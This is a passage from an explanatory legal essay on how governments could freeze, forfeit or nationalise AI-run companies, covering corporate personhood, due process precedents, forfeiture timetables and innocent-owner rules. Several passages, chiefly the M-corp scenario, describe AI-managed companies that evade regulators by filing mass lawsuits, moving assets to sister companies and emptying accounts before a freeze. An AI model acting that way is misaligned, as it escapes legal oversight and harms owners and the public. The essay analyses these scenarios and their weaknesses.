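# Due process, innocent owners and stakeholder resistance when a government tries to seize an AI-run company

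## AI-run companies, their human owners and the argument about seizure

An AI-run company is a business in which an AI system makes the day-to-day decisions while humans own some or all of the shares and collect the profit. The AI system sets prices, approves spending, chooses suppliers and handles customers. If such a company grew large, a government might want to take control away from the AI system, for example because the company had broken the law or because officials thought the software was gathering too much money and influence. How quickly a government could do this depends mostly on the rules for taking a company's property, which judges worked out in older cases about railroads, banks and steel mills. Little in those rules depends on whether a person or an AI system runs the company.

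The examples so far are small. The startup Skyfall AI wants to buy a software or online-retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, with less and less human involvement (Gil, 2026). An AI manager named Luna, a project of the firm Andon Labs, has already hired two people (Banapana, 2026). Lawmakers are planning for more. Delaware has proposed testing the AIC, a new legal entity for AI agents (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), and Argentina has a plan for AI-run companies that still depends on humans (The Next Web, 2026). *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run.

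### The company, its owners and its AI manager

An AI-run company involves three parties, and ordinary talk runs them together.

The company itself is a legal person. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) defines legal personhood as the recognised ability to bear rights and obligations, for instance to own property and to sue or be sued. Brakel traces the modern corporate version to the Dutch East India Company in 1602. The company alone owns its bank accounts, patents and servers.

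The human owners hold shares. They elect the directors and receive the dividends, but they do not own the servers. A government can therefore seize the company's assets, or it can seize the shares and leave the assets with the company.

The AI manager is the AI system that makes the decisions. It owns nothing and bears no legal responsibility. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops people who built, altered or used an AI system from answering a lawsuit over harm with the excuse that the system acted autonomously (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

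When someone says an AI "has" billions of dollars, legally the money belongs to a company, humans own that company, and the AI is software whose choices those owners let stand. The company's stakeholders are all the humans who gain from its survival, including its owners, employees, customers, lenders and residents of the places that tax it.

A hypothetical company is worth $20 billion under its AI manager, $6 billion under a replacement and $2 billion if a liquidator sells it in pieces. Public shareholders, including pension funds, own 60% of it, and a founder who doesn't read its reports owns the other 40%. The company has 300 employees and 50,000 business customers.

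| State of the example company | Whole company | Public shareholders (60%) | Founder (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI manager in place | $20 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion |
| Replacement manager | $6 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Sold in pieces | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion |

Going-concern value is what a working business is worth above the sale price of its separate assets. For this company, it is $18 billion with the AI manager and $4 billion without. A seizure that removes the AI manager would therefore destroy $14 billion, or 70% of the value of what the government seized. A treasury that wanted the money would consider this a failure, but officials who only wanted to end the AI manager's control of the money would consider it a success. Public shareholders would lose $8.4 billion in either case. The company has roughly one employee for every 167 customers,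 so most of the people with a reason to object would be savers and customers rather than staff.

### What rights the company has

American companies have held constitutional rights over their property since the 1880s. The case usually cited as the starting point is *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* (1886), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a railroad after California tried to collect more property tax from it because it had put up fences. The issue was so technical, Karlan writes in *Me, Inc*, that few people would have picked the case as a turning point. According to the syllabus, the summary at the head of the decision, corporations are persons under the clause of the Fourteenth Amendment that forbids a state to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws.

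Due process requires a government that deprives a person of property to give that person notice and a fair hearing. It is separate from equal protection, which promises like treatment. An early and plain statement that companies can claim due process comes from a case in which a Minneapolis and St. Louis Railway train killed three hogs at an unfenced spot in Kossuth County, Iowa. An Iowa statute let the owner collect double the hogs' value if the railway failed to pay within thirty days of notice, and a justice of the peace awarded $24. The railway took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, arguing that double damages took its property without due process and singled out railroads for harsher treatment.

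*Minneapolis and St. Louis Railway Company v. Beckwith* (1889) was a dispute over the price of some pigs that reached the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice Field agreed with the railway's lawyer that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment and can invoke the constitutional guarantees of property. But he ruled against the railway, reasoning that a state may put special duties on a dangerous line of business and that a penalty for neglecting such a duty is not a deprivation without due process. Both sides of the argument about AI-run companies can use this case.

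A passage quoted in *County of San Mateo v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, another railroad case of the same decade, gives a reason for granting an artificial person such rights: a trading company's property is really the property of its members, so a state that takes it without due process is taking it from them. On that reasoning, it doesn't matter who or what manages the company. If software replaced a human chief executive, the pension funds invested in the example company would still stand to lose their $12 billion. Without human owners, there is very little left to support the reasoning. Courts could go on applying the rule to an ownerless company out of habit, but a government lawyer would have a decent argument that they should stop.

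Both decisions concern the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states. A federal seizure would fall under the Fifth Amendment, which has its own due process clause and requires just compensation when government takes private property for public use. Federal courts have long heard companies' claims under both clauses. The property article in the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights expressly protects "every natural or legal person", so companies in Europe don't need a ruling like *Santa Clara* to be covered.

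### The AI manager has none of them

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds no AI or other autonomous system with legal personhood. The Marshall Islands and Wyoming can look like exceptions because they recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which members govern through code on a blockchain, but they recognise the organisation and not any software inside it. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) identifies one possible exception, Saudi Arabia's purported grant of citizenship to a robot named Sophia in 2017.

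Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 statute forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise it. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and four enacted laws, the fourth being North Dakota's, but Liebman reads that law as a general definition of "person" with no ban in it. More bills are on the way, including one in Kentucky from Representative Adrielle Camuel. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that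 it would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Voters seem to support such limits. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters wanted AI always treated as a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

None of these laws takes personhood away from companies. Liebman points out that the Idaho and Utah laws deny personhood to animals, nature and AI but preserve it for corporations, which are also nonhuman. North Dakota's bill would have barred personhood for corporations too, but legislators removed that part. Tennessee's code now excludes software from "person", but the state also lets a limited liability company run itself by smart contract, according to the forum post *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*.

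Banning AI systems from management positions would restrict AI-run companies more than denying AI systems legal personhood. Ohio House Bill 469 would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company. Even then, the company would still exist and keep its property, rights and lawyers.

### Who instructs the lawyers

A company's rights do little to protect it unless someone hires a lawyer and decides what to argue. When software manages the company, it may be unclear who would do this.

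Formally, the board acts for the company. Rhee (2025) observes in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that current American law requires corporate managers to be natural persons. The Model Business Corporation Act, the template for many state statutes, calls for a board of one or more individuals. The AI manager also can't be the board's legal agent. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, cites the standard American restatement of agency law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it that can be neither principal nor agent. An email from the AI manager to a law firm therefore counts as an instruction only because humans with authority to act for the company back it.

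An AI-run company also needs a human lawyer in US federal court, because corporations must appear there through licensed counsel. The Supreme Court restated this rule in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993). The rule conflicts with *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018), which says that corporations can act as their own lawyers and that a superintelligent manager could therefore become a kind of super-lawyer.

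In practice, the example company's AI manager would probably choose the law firm, draft the arguments and recommend a strategy, and the directors would approve all this with little scrutiny. Their approval would be weak authority for the lawsuit, but it is likely to be enough. A judge who doubts that the company authorised a lawsuit will normally look for a board resolution and won't ask who proposed suing.

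A government can also put pressure on the human board. Directors have their reputations and personal liability to worry about, and they can settle a case over the AI manager's objection. If a court replaces the board with a government appointee, the appointee generally takes over the company's legal affairs too, and might drop its defence. Resistance to the seizure would then depend mainly on the owners' own claims.

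Bayern describes a way for a company to operate without human control. A person forms a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement that binds it to act as an algorithm directs, and then withdraws as its only member. Under the uniform act on such companies, one that goes ninety consecutive days without a member must dissolve. To avoid this, Bayern proposes that the founder form two companies, make each a member of the other, and leave both. Bayern argued in 2016 that existing law already permitted this, though courts might not agree. The pair would have property and contracts, but no pension funds and no founder who could object that the government had taken $8 billion from a human being.

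### Four forms of seizure

Seizure here means any government act that takes a company's assets, shares or management away from whoever held them, temporarily or permanently. It has four main forms, which range from the least government control over the company to the most.

A freeze, legally the mildest form of seizure, leaves ownership unchanged but forbids anyone to use or transfer the assets. If the order covered all of the example company's accounts, the company could not pay its 300 employees or its computing bills, and its 50,000 customers would notice within days. A freeze may therefore be among the harshest forms in practice, because a total freeze that lasts can push a business worth $20 billion down toward its $2 billion break-up price.

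Under temporary control, a government or a court appoints someone to run the company, often called a receiver or conservator. Shareholders keep their shares but lose their say in how the company is run. The damage depends almost entirely on whether the appointee keeps the AI manager working under supervision. If so, the company may keep most of its $20 billion value. If the appointee switches the AI off, the company is worth $6 billion.

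Forfeiture is the permanent loss of property to the government, without compensation, because of the property's link to an offence. It covers only property with the required connection to the offence, which might be one bank account or the founder's whole 40% stake. Owners who did not know of the offence, or who did what could reasonably be expected of them to stop it, may have an innocent-owner defence.

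Purchase or nationalisation moves the entire company into public ownership, by agreement or by compulsion, even if nobody has broken the law. In the United States a compulsory acquisition is a taking, so the government must pay, and the argument is then about how much. For the example company, the possible amounts range from $2 billion to $20 billion.

This order is based on how much of the company the state ends up with. An owner would rank the forms differently and put forfeiture last, because owners receive no compensation for it.

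Dissolution is related to these four but separate from them. When a state dissolves a company, the legal person ceases to exist and the AI manager loses the company it ran, but whatever remains after creditors are paid goes to the shareholders rather than the treasury.

### The dispute

Some people who think about powerful AI regard wealth as a weak route to power for an AI system. Money in a bank is a claim enforced by courts and police, and the same state can freeze, tax or take it. An AI system that wanted lasting power would need something a judge cannot cancel. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) applies a version of this argument to companies, saying that states create them and may dissolve them at their discretion, so an AI-run corporation already has an off-switch.

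In the United States, the government can dissolve a solvent company against its will, but usually not at its own discretion. An attorney general generally has to prove grounds in court, such as fraud in obtaining the charter or abuse of the company's powers.

The reply to the weak-route view builds on that judge. It has four premises:

1. To take an AI's wealth, the state would have to act against a company, and the company has constitutional rights.
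2. Humans with lawful interests in the company would invoke those rights, and their own.
3. Their doing so would delay the seizure, put a price on it, or block it.
4. The delay would be long enough to matter.

The premise about rights is the best supported, with more than a century of case law behind it. But *Beckwith* shows that a company can have the right and still lose the case.

Human owners would probably sue if the sums were large. A pension fund's trustees, for example, have a legal duty to their members and could hardly ignore the fund's share of an $8.4 billion loss. The founder is a less certain ally, because someone who holds 40% of the shares and reads no reports could be accused of being a nominee, who holds property in name but has no real control over it. But a nominee normally holds property for somebody else, and the AI manager cannot own anything, so it is unclear who else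 the shares would belong to. Most of the human owners would probably stop resisting if they were offered close to $20 billion, whatever the AI manager recommended.

The premise about delay, price and blocking covers three different outcomes that are often confused. The strong version of the argument is that the protections would block some seizures, because a court would forbid them and the company would carry on as before. The weak version is only that the protections would make a seizure slow or expensive. Supporting the strong version requires cases in which a government attempted a seizure, lost and did not later succeed. The weak version requires only a record of how long such disputes last and what they cost. Price alone will not protect the example company from a rich state, since $20 billion is well under 1% of annual US federal spending, but it might well protect the company from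 a small one.

The effect of a delay depends on who controls the assets during the case. If a court freezes the example company's accounts on the first day of a four-year case, the delay hurts the owners, and the AI manager gains nothing because it has no money to spend. If the company can trade freely until final judgment, the AI manager has four years to earn, hire, lobby, and move operations abroad. For the weak version of the argument, then, when the assets are frozen probably matters more than how long the case lasts, and the argument is strongest where a court must hear the company before anyone freezes or seizes its assets.

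### Many companies at once

In December 2026 Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute published a scenario involving thousands of AI-managed companies, which they call machine corporations, or M-corps. According to Markovic's account of their paper, the M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, whose law already allows decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges all at once, moves any assets regulators could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one computer user poses as many, though here each false identity is a registered company with the right to sue.

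Part of the idea predates Hoel and Aguirre. Yampolskiy quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki on companies controlled by an algorithm: if copies exist in three jurisdictions, revoking the charter of one or seizing the assets of another does not affect the third. LoPucki estimated that creating a new entity takes an hour and costs seventy dollars in some places. Hoel and Aguirre add the coordinated use of the courts and the observation that deterrence also fails. An M-corp that breaks the law risks only a fine or dissolution, so it can break any rule when the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, whereas a human rival must also consider the chance of prison. Evidence of an M-corp's intent would also be hard to handle, because it would be in reasoning logs that might run to millions or billions of documents.

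This scenario is untested, and parts of it look weaker on inspection. A lawsuit stops a regulator only if a judge orders a pause, and a judge facing a thousand near-identical petitions can group them and decide one. Once officials are pursuing a company, courts can punish and sometimes reverse transfers that move its assets out of reach, provided the assets stay where a cooperating court can find them. Speed is a harder problem. If forming a new company takes an hour and obtaining a freezing order takes a day, each order will reach an account that has already been emptied. Hoel and Aguirre leave open how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

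The M-corp scenario also differs from the four premises in what obstructs seizure. Brakel quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari on the fear of corporations with "no human behind" them that lobby politicians and sue people. The M-corps are many such corporations, protected by their number and speed, while the example company is protected by the people who have a stake in it. These defences are hard to combine. If an AI manager tried to save the example company by moving its assets to sister companies, it would be emptying a business in which pension funds hold $12 billion, and the funds' lawyers would oppose the AI manager in court, quite possibly on the same side as the government. Moving assets this way works best for companies without real owners, which also have the fewest people to plead for them.

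## Due process: what hearing the company is owed, and when

A government that wants to keep a company's property permanently has to offer the company a hearing. Judges disagree much more about whether the hearing must come before officials first freeze or seize the property. The timing matters a great deal for an AI-run company because an early freeze leaves the AI manager with no money to spend.

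### The Mathews test

Judges usually decide what procedure the government owes by weighing three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's Social Security disability benefits after reading a questionnaire and medical reports, and he argued that they should have held a full hearing before the payments ended. Justice Powell, who wrote the Court's opinion, weighed:

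1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

Eldridge lost. Justice Powell thought the medical reports were fairly reliable. Eldridge could also reply in writing, and he would get full back pay if he won at a later hearing.

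A court that lifts a freeze on the example company after a year can return every dollar and still leave the owners with little more than the $2 billion break-up price. Back pay is therefore a poor model for compensating them, and the private interest weighs heavily in favour of an early hearing.

The risk of error is harder to judge. A judge who approves a freeze in private has heard only from the government, whose account of an AI manager may rest on a technical misunderstanding or on a few passages from logs that nobody has read in full. The company's engineers could correct some of these errors. But government lawyers can cite Powell's point about documents. If the company is accused of sending $30 million to a sanctioned bank on a certain day, the bank records will show whether it did, and a live hearing adds little.

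The government's interest is mostly in speed, and that interest is stronger when software runs the company. A human treasurer who learned of a coming freeze would have to find another bank and talk colleagues into the transfer, while an AI manager with payment authority could empty the accounts before the company's lawyers finished reading the notice. The need for speed is weaker for the founder's shares, because selling $8 billion of stock takes time and leaves a record.

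The factors can conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose a prior hearing would cut the chance of a mistaken freeze from 10% to 5%, and a mistaken freeze would destroy $18 billion. The hearing is then worth $900 million to the owners. If the warning also created a 20% chance that $1 billion in cash would vanish, the expected cost to the government would be $200 million. On those numbers, the company should get its hearing. But judges don't do this calculation, and officials who fear what the AI manager would do with the $1 billion won't accept $200 million as the full measure of that risk.

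### When the government may seize first

Due process normally requires a hearing before property is seized. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), Margarita Fuentes had bought a stove and a stereo on instalments and still owed about $200 when she and the store disagreed over repairs. The store filled in a form, a court clerk stamped it, and a deputy sheriff took both items the same day. The Supreme Court struck down the Florida law that allowed this, along with a similar Pennsylvania law. It still permitted seizure without a hearing in "extraordinary situations", where an important public interest is at stake, speed is essential, and a government official rather than a private creditor decides that the seizure is necessary. Its examples included collecting taxes, removing contaminated food and closing failing banks.

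*Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974) fell within that exception. Officials in Puerto Rico seized a leased yacht after finding marijuana aboard, without warning the leasing company. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure, in large part because an owner with advance notice could have moved, hidden or destroyed the yacht. The same concern applies to money in a bank account, which is easier to move than a yacht.

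After *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a government would struggle to argue that a freeze needs no hearing because the owner still owns everything. A man who was suing Brian Doehr over an alleged assault used a Connecticut statute to obtain a $75,000 attachment on Doehr's house without warning. Doehr could still live there, but the attachment clouded his title and made it harder to sell the house or borrow against it. The Court held that this was a deprivation and that Connecticut's procedure was unconstitutional. Freezing all of a company's accounts is a much heavier burden. However, Doehr's opponent was a private litigant, and a government acting against an alleged crime would have a stronger case.

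In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), federal agents seized a house in Hawaii more than four years after police had found 89 pounds of marijuana in it. They had a warrant but gave the owner no advance notice. The Court ruled 5–4 that, without an emergency, the government must give notice and a hearing before seizing real estate for forfeiture. It reasoned that a house can't be moved out of reach and that a court can prevent its sale by less drastic means. Justice Kennedy added that the government profits from forfeiture, which is another reason to hear the owner's side.

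Under these cases, different parts of one company would get different treatment. The example company's bank accounts resemble the yacht, and any land it owns is like the house. The founder's 40% stake falls in between, and a judge could forbid a sale of the shares until a hearing while letting the founder keep voting them.

*Culley v. Marshall* (2024) concerned the wait after a seizure. Halima Culley and Lena Sutton had lent their cars to other people, and Alabama police seized the cars in drug arrests. Both women won them back after more than a year. They argued that the state owed them an early hearing on whether it could hold the cars while the forfeiture cases were pending. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling 6–3 that due process requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate preliminary one.

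Courts decide whether a hearing is timely by looking at the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner demanded a hearing, and whether the delay harmed the owner's defence. In *United States v. $8,850* (1983), the Court accepted a delay of 18 months before the government filed its case. Few businesses would last that long without their working capital. Congress could require an initial hearing by statute. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *DUE PROCESS Act of 2016*, would have added one to the federal forfeiture statute, but it never became law.

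### The federal forfeiture timetable

Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against property, so the government can bring it without charging anyone with a crime. Section 983 of title 18, the U.S. Code's *General rules for civil forfeiture proceedings* (2022), contains the timetable. Its strictest deadlines apply when an agency begins the forfeiture itself, without a judge:

- **Notice.** The agency must write to interested parties as soon as practicable, and within 60 days of the seizure. The limit is 90 days if state or local police made the seizure. Agency headquarters can add 30 days, and a judge can add 60 at a time, if notice would endanger someone or seriously harm an investigation. An agency that misses the deadline must return the property but can start again later.
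- **Claim.** An owner who objects has until the date in the letter, which must be at least 35 days after the agency mailed it. An owner who never received the letter has 30 days from the last published notice. The claim must identify the property and the owner's interest, and someone must swear to it, so a human would have to sign for an AI-run company.
- **Complaint.** A claim forces the matter into court. The government then has 90 days to file a complaint, obtain an indictment that names the property, or give the property back. A judge can extend this for good cause. If the government simply misses the deadline, it loses the right to civil forfeiture of that property for that offence.
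- **Claim in court and answer.** After the government serves its complaint, owners have 30 days to file a claim in court. The statute allows them another 20 days to answer the complaint, and the federal court rules now allow 21.

At trial the government has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities.

Most of this would not help the example company. Agencies can use the administrative route only for property worth up to $500,000, with exceptions such as cash. For large bank balances or the founder's shares, prosecutors would go straight to court, and courts have generally held that the 60-day and 90-day limits don't apply to cases that start there.

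In court, prosecutors file a complaint and ask a judge to find probable cause, which the judge can do without hearing from the company. The judge then issues a warrant for the property. Prosecutors who aren't ready to file can ask for a restraining order. This normally requires notice and a hearing, and the order lasts up to 90 days. If notice would put the property at risk, a judge can grant an order without notifying the company first, for up to 14 days, with extensions for good cause.

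### Release for hardship

Congress provided for businesses that can't survive the wait. An owner who has filed a claim can ask the government to return the property during the case, and can petition a court if the government hasn't released it after 15 days. The judge is supposed to rule within 30 days. The owner has to show a right to possess the property, ties to the community that make it likely the property will still be there for trial, and a substantial hardship. The statute lists "preventing the functioning of a business" as an example of hardship, and the hardship must outweigh the risk that someone will hide or transfer the property.

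Congress excluded cash and electronic funds from this rule unless they are the assets of a legitimate business. The example company would rely on that exception, and its chances would depend on the accusation. It would still be a legitimate business if it had made one illegal payment among thousands of ordinary sales, but the exception would help little if prosecutors alleged that the sales themselves were fraudulent.

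The judge also cannot release property that is likely to be used for further crimes, and this exclusion might do the company more damage. Prosecutors would point out that the money would go back to the same AI manager that made the illegal payment. The company's best answer might be to offer to have a human approve every large transfer, or to replace the manager. It could then win its petition and recover its money, but the AI manager would still lose control. If the replacement were permanent, the owners would be left with a business worth $6 billion instead of $20 billion.

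### Criminal charges and money for lawyers

Prosecutors can also freeze assets in a criminal case. They cannot indict the AI manager, so they would have to charge the company or a human. Section 853(e) of title 21 lets a judge restrain property without a prior hearing once an indictment alleges that the property is subject to forfeiture. Before an indictment, the rules resemble those for civil restraining orders. A judge can restrain property for up to 90 days after notice and a hearing, or for up to 14 days without notice. A later challenge is difficult. In *Kaley v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that defendants who want to use frozen money to pay their lawyers cannot contest the grand jury's finding of probable cause.

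They can argue that the money is unconnected to the alleged offence. Prosecutors accused Sila Luis of health-care fraud worth about $45 million and froze $2 million that was unrelated to the alleged fraud. In *Luis v. United States* (2016) the Court held that the Sixth Amendment right to counsel protects untainted money that a defendant needs to hire a lawyer of their choice. The example company would have plenty of untainted revenue unless prosecutors could tie its whole business to the offence.

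The right covers only reasonable legal fees, so the company could pay its lawyers and still be unable to pay for computing. Only criminal defendants have this right, so a company in a civil forfeiture case cannot invoke *Luis* and is in that respect less protected than it would be under indictment.

### Two timelines for the example company

Suppose prosecutors file a civil forfeiture complaint against the example company's operating accounts on January 4, 2027. The dates up to March follow from the statute and the federal court rules. The later dates are guesses about how long a busy court would take.

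| Date | Nobody contests the case | The company contests everything |
|---|---|---|
| January 4, 2027 | Prosecutors file; a judge approves the freeze in private | Same |
| January 5 | No claim | The company files a sworn claim and asks for hardship release |
| January 12 | Prosecutors mail notices and post one online | Same |
| January 21 | No action | The company petitions the court for release |
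| January 26 | No action | The company's answer is due |
| February 16 | Earliest deadline for people who got a letter | Lenders and others file claims |
| February 22 | No action | The ruling on hardship release is due |
| Mid-March | Deadline for everybody else | Evidence-gathering begins |
| April 2027 | The court enters judgment by default and the government owns the money | Evidence-gathering continues |
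| Autumn 2028 | Case closed | Trial |
| Early 2030 | Case closed | Appeal court rules |
| Late 2030 | Case closed | Supreme Court declines to hear the case |

Contesting the case lengthens it from three months to almost four years. Prosecutors could extend it further, because a judge must pause a civil forfeiture case if the exchange of evidence would harm a related criminal investigation.

The ruling on hardship release matters more to the business than the trial. That ruling comes seven weeks after the freeze, if the judge keeps to the schedule. By then the company will have missed about three paydays for its 300 employees, unless a lender funds the payroll.

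### Winning on notice without getting the property back

Charities and companies have won rulings that the government gave them too little notice. They have had less success in recovering what they lost.

The US Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, in February 2006 while it investigated suspected links to Hamas. In 2009 a federal judge held that the Treasury had violated due process by giving the charity too little notice and no meaningful chance to respond. The judge also held that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment and needed a warrant. The case settled, and KindHearts gave away its remaining money and closed.

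In a similar case, the Treasury froze the assets of Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, an Oregon charity, in 2004. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the western states agreed that the Treasury had given the charity inadequate notice of its reasons and should have obtained a warrant. But the court thought better notice would not have changed the result, and it left the terrorism designation in place. It also accepted that the Treasury could act before giving notice, because the charity might have moved its money abroad if warned. The warrant requirement at least means that a judge must approve the freeze, though without hearing from the owner.

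*Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) involved an ordinary commercial company. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm companies near a Navy training site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but did not cancel the order. The two sides settled in 2015.

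The same court extended this line of cases in August 2026, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on a public list of "Chinese military companies" without first showing it the evidence. Judge Garcia (2026) held that due process required notice and a chance to respond before the listing. The Pentagon had argued that companies with advance notice might move assets into new entities and hide who owned them. Garcia required specific reasons to expect this of Hesai, which is publicly traded like the example company, and found none. Hesai still stayed on the list while the Pentagon repaired its procedure.

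European law has reached much the same position. In *Kadi* (2008) the EU's highest court annulled a freeze on the assets of a Saudi businessman and a foundation in Sweden because officials had never told them what the evidence against them was. The court accepted that a first freeze must come without warning, and it left this one in force for up to three months so that officials could correct the procedure.

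### The Anthropic designation

The most recent test involves Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, though humans run the company and nobody has seized its property. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The government then formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

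The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, set aside one designation, partly because Anthropic had received no notice or hearing beforehand. The judge applied the *Mathews* test and gave particular weight to the risk of error. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence from Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the judge concluded that the company could readily have explained this if asked. The judge also found no emergency, and contrasted the case with *Al Haramain*, where the money might have been moved.

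Anthropic lost in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to give notice after acting. The majority added that any breach of the statute's own notice rules was harmless, because the Pentagon had sent its reasons on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026) records Anthropic's objection in July that a decision in June could not repair what went wrong in March.

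The Anthropic ruling fits awkwardly with *Hesai*, which the same court decided five weeks earlier. Hesai won because it had no chance to answer the evidence before the decision became final. Anthropic got its chance afterwards, before the official who had already ruled against it, and the court treated its failure to change that official's mind as proof that earlier notice would have made no difference. If other courts adopt that reasoning, a government could seize a company first, invite objections, reject them, and then argue that the lack of an earlier hearing did no harm.

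On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November 2026. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned several panel rulings that favoured the executive.

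The example company would be in a stronger position than Anthropic in two ways. Anthropic lost its eligibility for government work, so it had to rely on a doctrine that combines damage to reputation with a loss of legal status, whereas a company with frozen accounts has plainly lost the use of its property. A government also has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to take over someone else's business.

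The example company would be in a weaker position than Anthropic on urgency, because its accounts can be emptied, whereas the Pentagon already had Anthropic's disputed software. The company might also struggle to produce witnesses. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work gave sworn evidence about how Claude operates. An AI manager cannot take an oath, and a director who approves its decisions without understanding them would not be a convincing witness.

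### Whether a freeze defeats the protection

Due process governs how the government takes property, and a government that follows the procedure and proves its case can keep what it took. Due process may still protect the company in the meantime if the hearing comes early enough. *Good* supports a hearing that early for land and perhaps for shares. For bank accounts, the hearing may come too late, because prosecutors can freeze them on the first day without first notifying the company. *Calero-Toledo* and *Culley* mostly support this view.

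Defenders of the company can answer that a freeze described as temporary may destroy the business, as happened to the file-storage company Megaupload. In January 2012, US authorities shut it down and had its assets frozen based on an indictment. The business never reopened. More than twelve years later, its founder, Kim Dotcom, was still fighting extradition from New Zealand and had not been tried.

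A judge may leave a freeze in place even if it is destructive. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Anthropic designation during the case. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the judges thought the company would likely suffer some irreparable harm. With a military conflict under way, they described the company's side of the balance as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Another court could describe an $18 billion loss to pension funds and a founder in the same way.

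The argument that a freeze will destroy the business is better suited to winning a partial release. Prosecutors rarely gain by ruining a business whose value they hope to collect, and a judge can let a company pay wages and suppliers from frozen accounts while an independent person monitors the payments. If the example company fights hard for the first two months, it will probably be allowed to keep trading under supervision, with a human approving its transfers. The owners would keep much of their money, but whether the AI manager kept any power would depend on how often the human refused a transfer.

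An AI manager's earlier conduct would affect its company's chance of a hearing before a freeze. Under *Hesai*, officials who want to skip notice need specific reasons to expect evasion, which the Pentagon lacked in that case. Officials would have few such reasons if the company had kept its money in the same two banks for years. But if the AI manager had been shifting funds between sister companies at night, as in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, the transfer records would give them those reasons.

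## Innocent owners: which people can get their property back

Forfeiture requires an offence, so a government cannot use it just because it thinks an AI manager controls too much money. It would have to buy the company or find some other power. The Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015) calls modern forfeiture "a creature of statute", so a legislature has to name the crimes that trigger it and the property it covers. Section 981 of title 18, in the U.S. Code (2010), begins its list of forfeitable property with property involved in money laundering and property traceable to it. When prosecutors claim that someone used property to commit a crime, they must also prove a "substantial connection" between the property and the crime. The example company's patents and office leases would usually fall outside such a case, unless the whole business was a fraud.

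Money is easier to seize. Prosecutors who sue within a year of the offence don't have to find the original dollars, because section 984 lets them take identical money from the same account. If an AI manager spent tainted money on computing and then refilled the account from honest sales, prosecutors could still take the new money if they sued in time.

Once prosecutors allege an offence, nearly everyone with a stake in the company will say they had nothing to do with it. Even if they are all telling the truth, most of them will have no defence when the government takes the company's money rather than their shares.

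### Innocence and the Constitution

In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Tina Bennis had no constitutional right to compensation when Michigan took a car she owned with her husband, John. The couple had recently paid $600 for the 11-year-old Pontiac. Detroit police caught John in it with a prostitute, and Michigan sued to have the car declared a public nuisance and forfeited. Tina had not known what he would use it for. The trial judge could have awarded her half of the sale price but thought there would be practically nothing left after costs.

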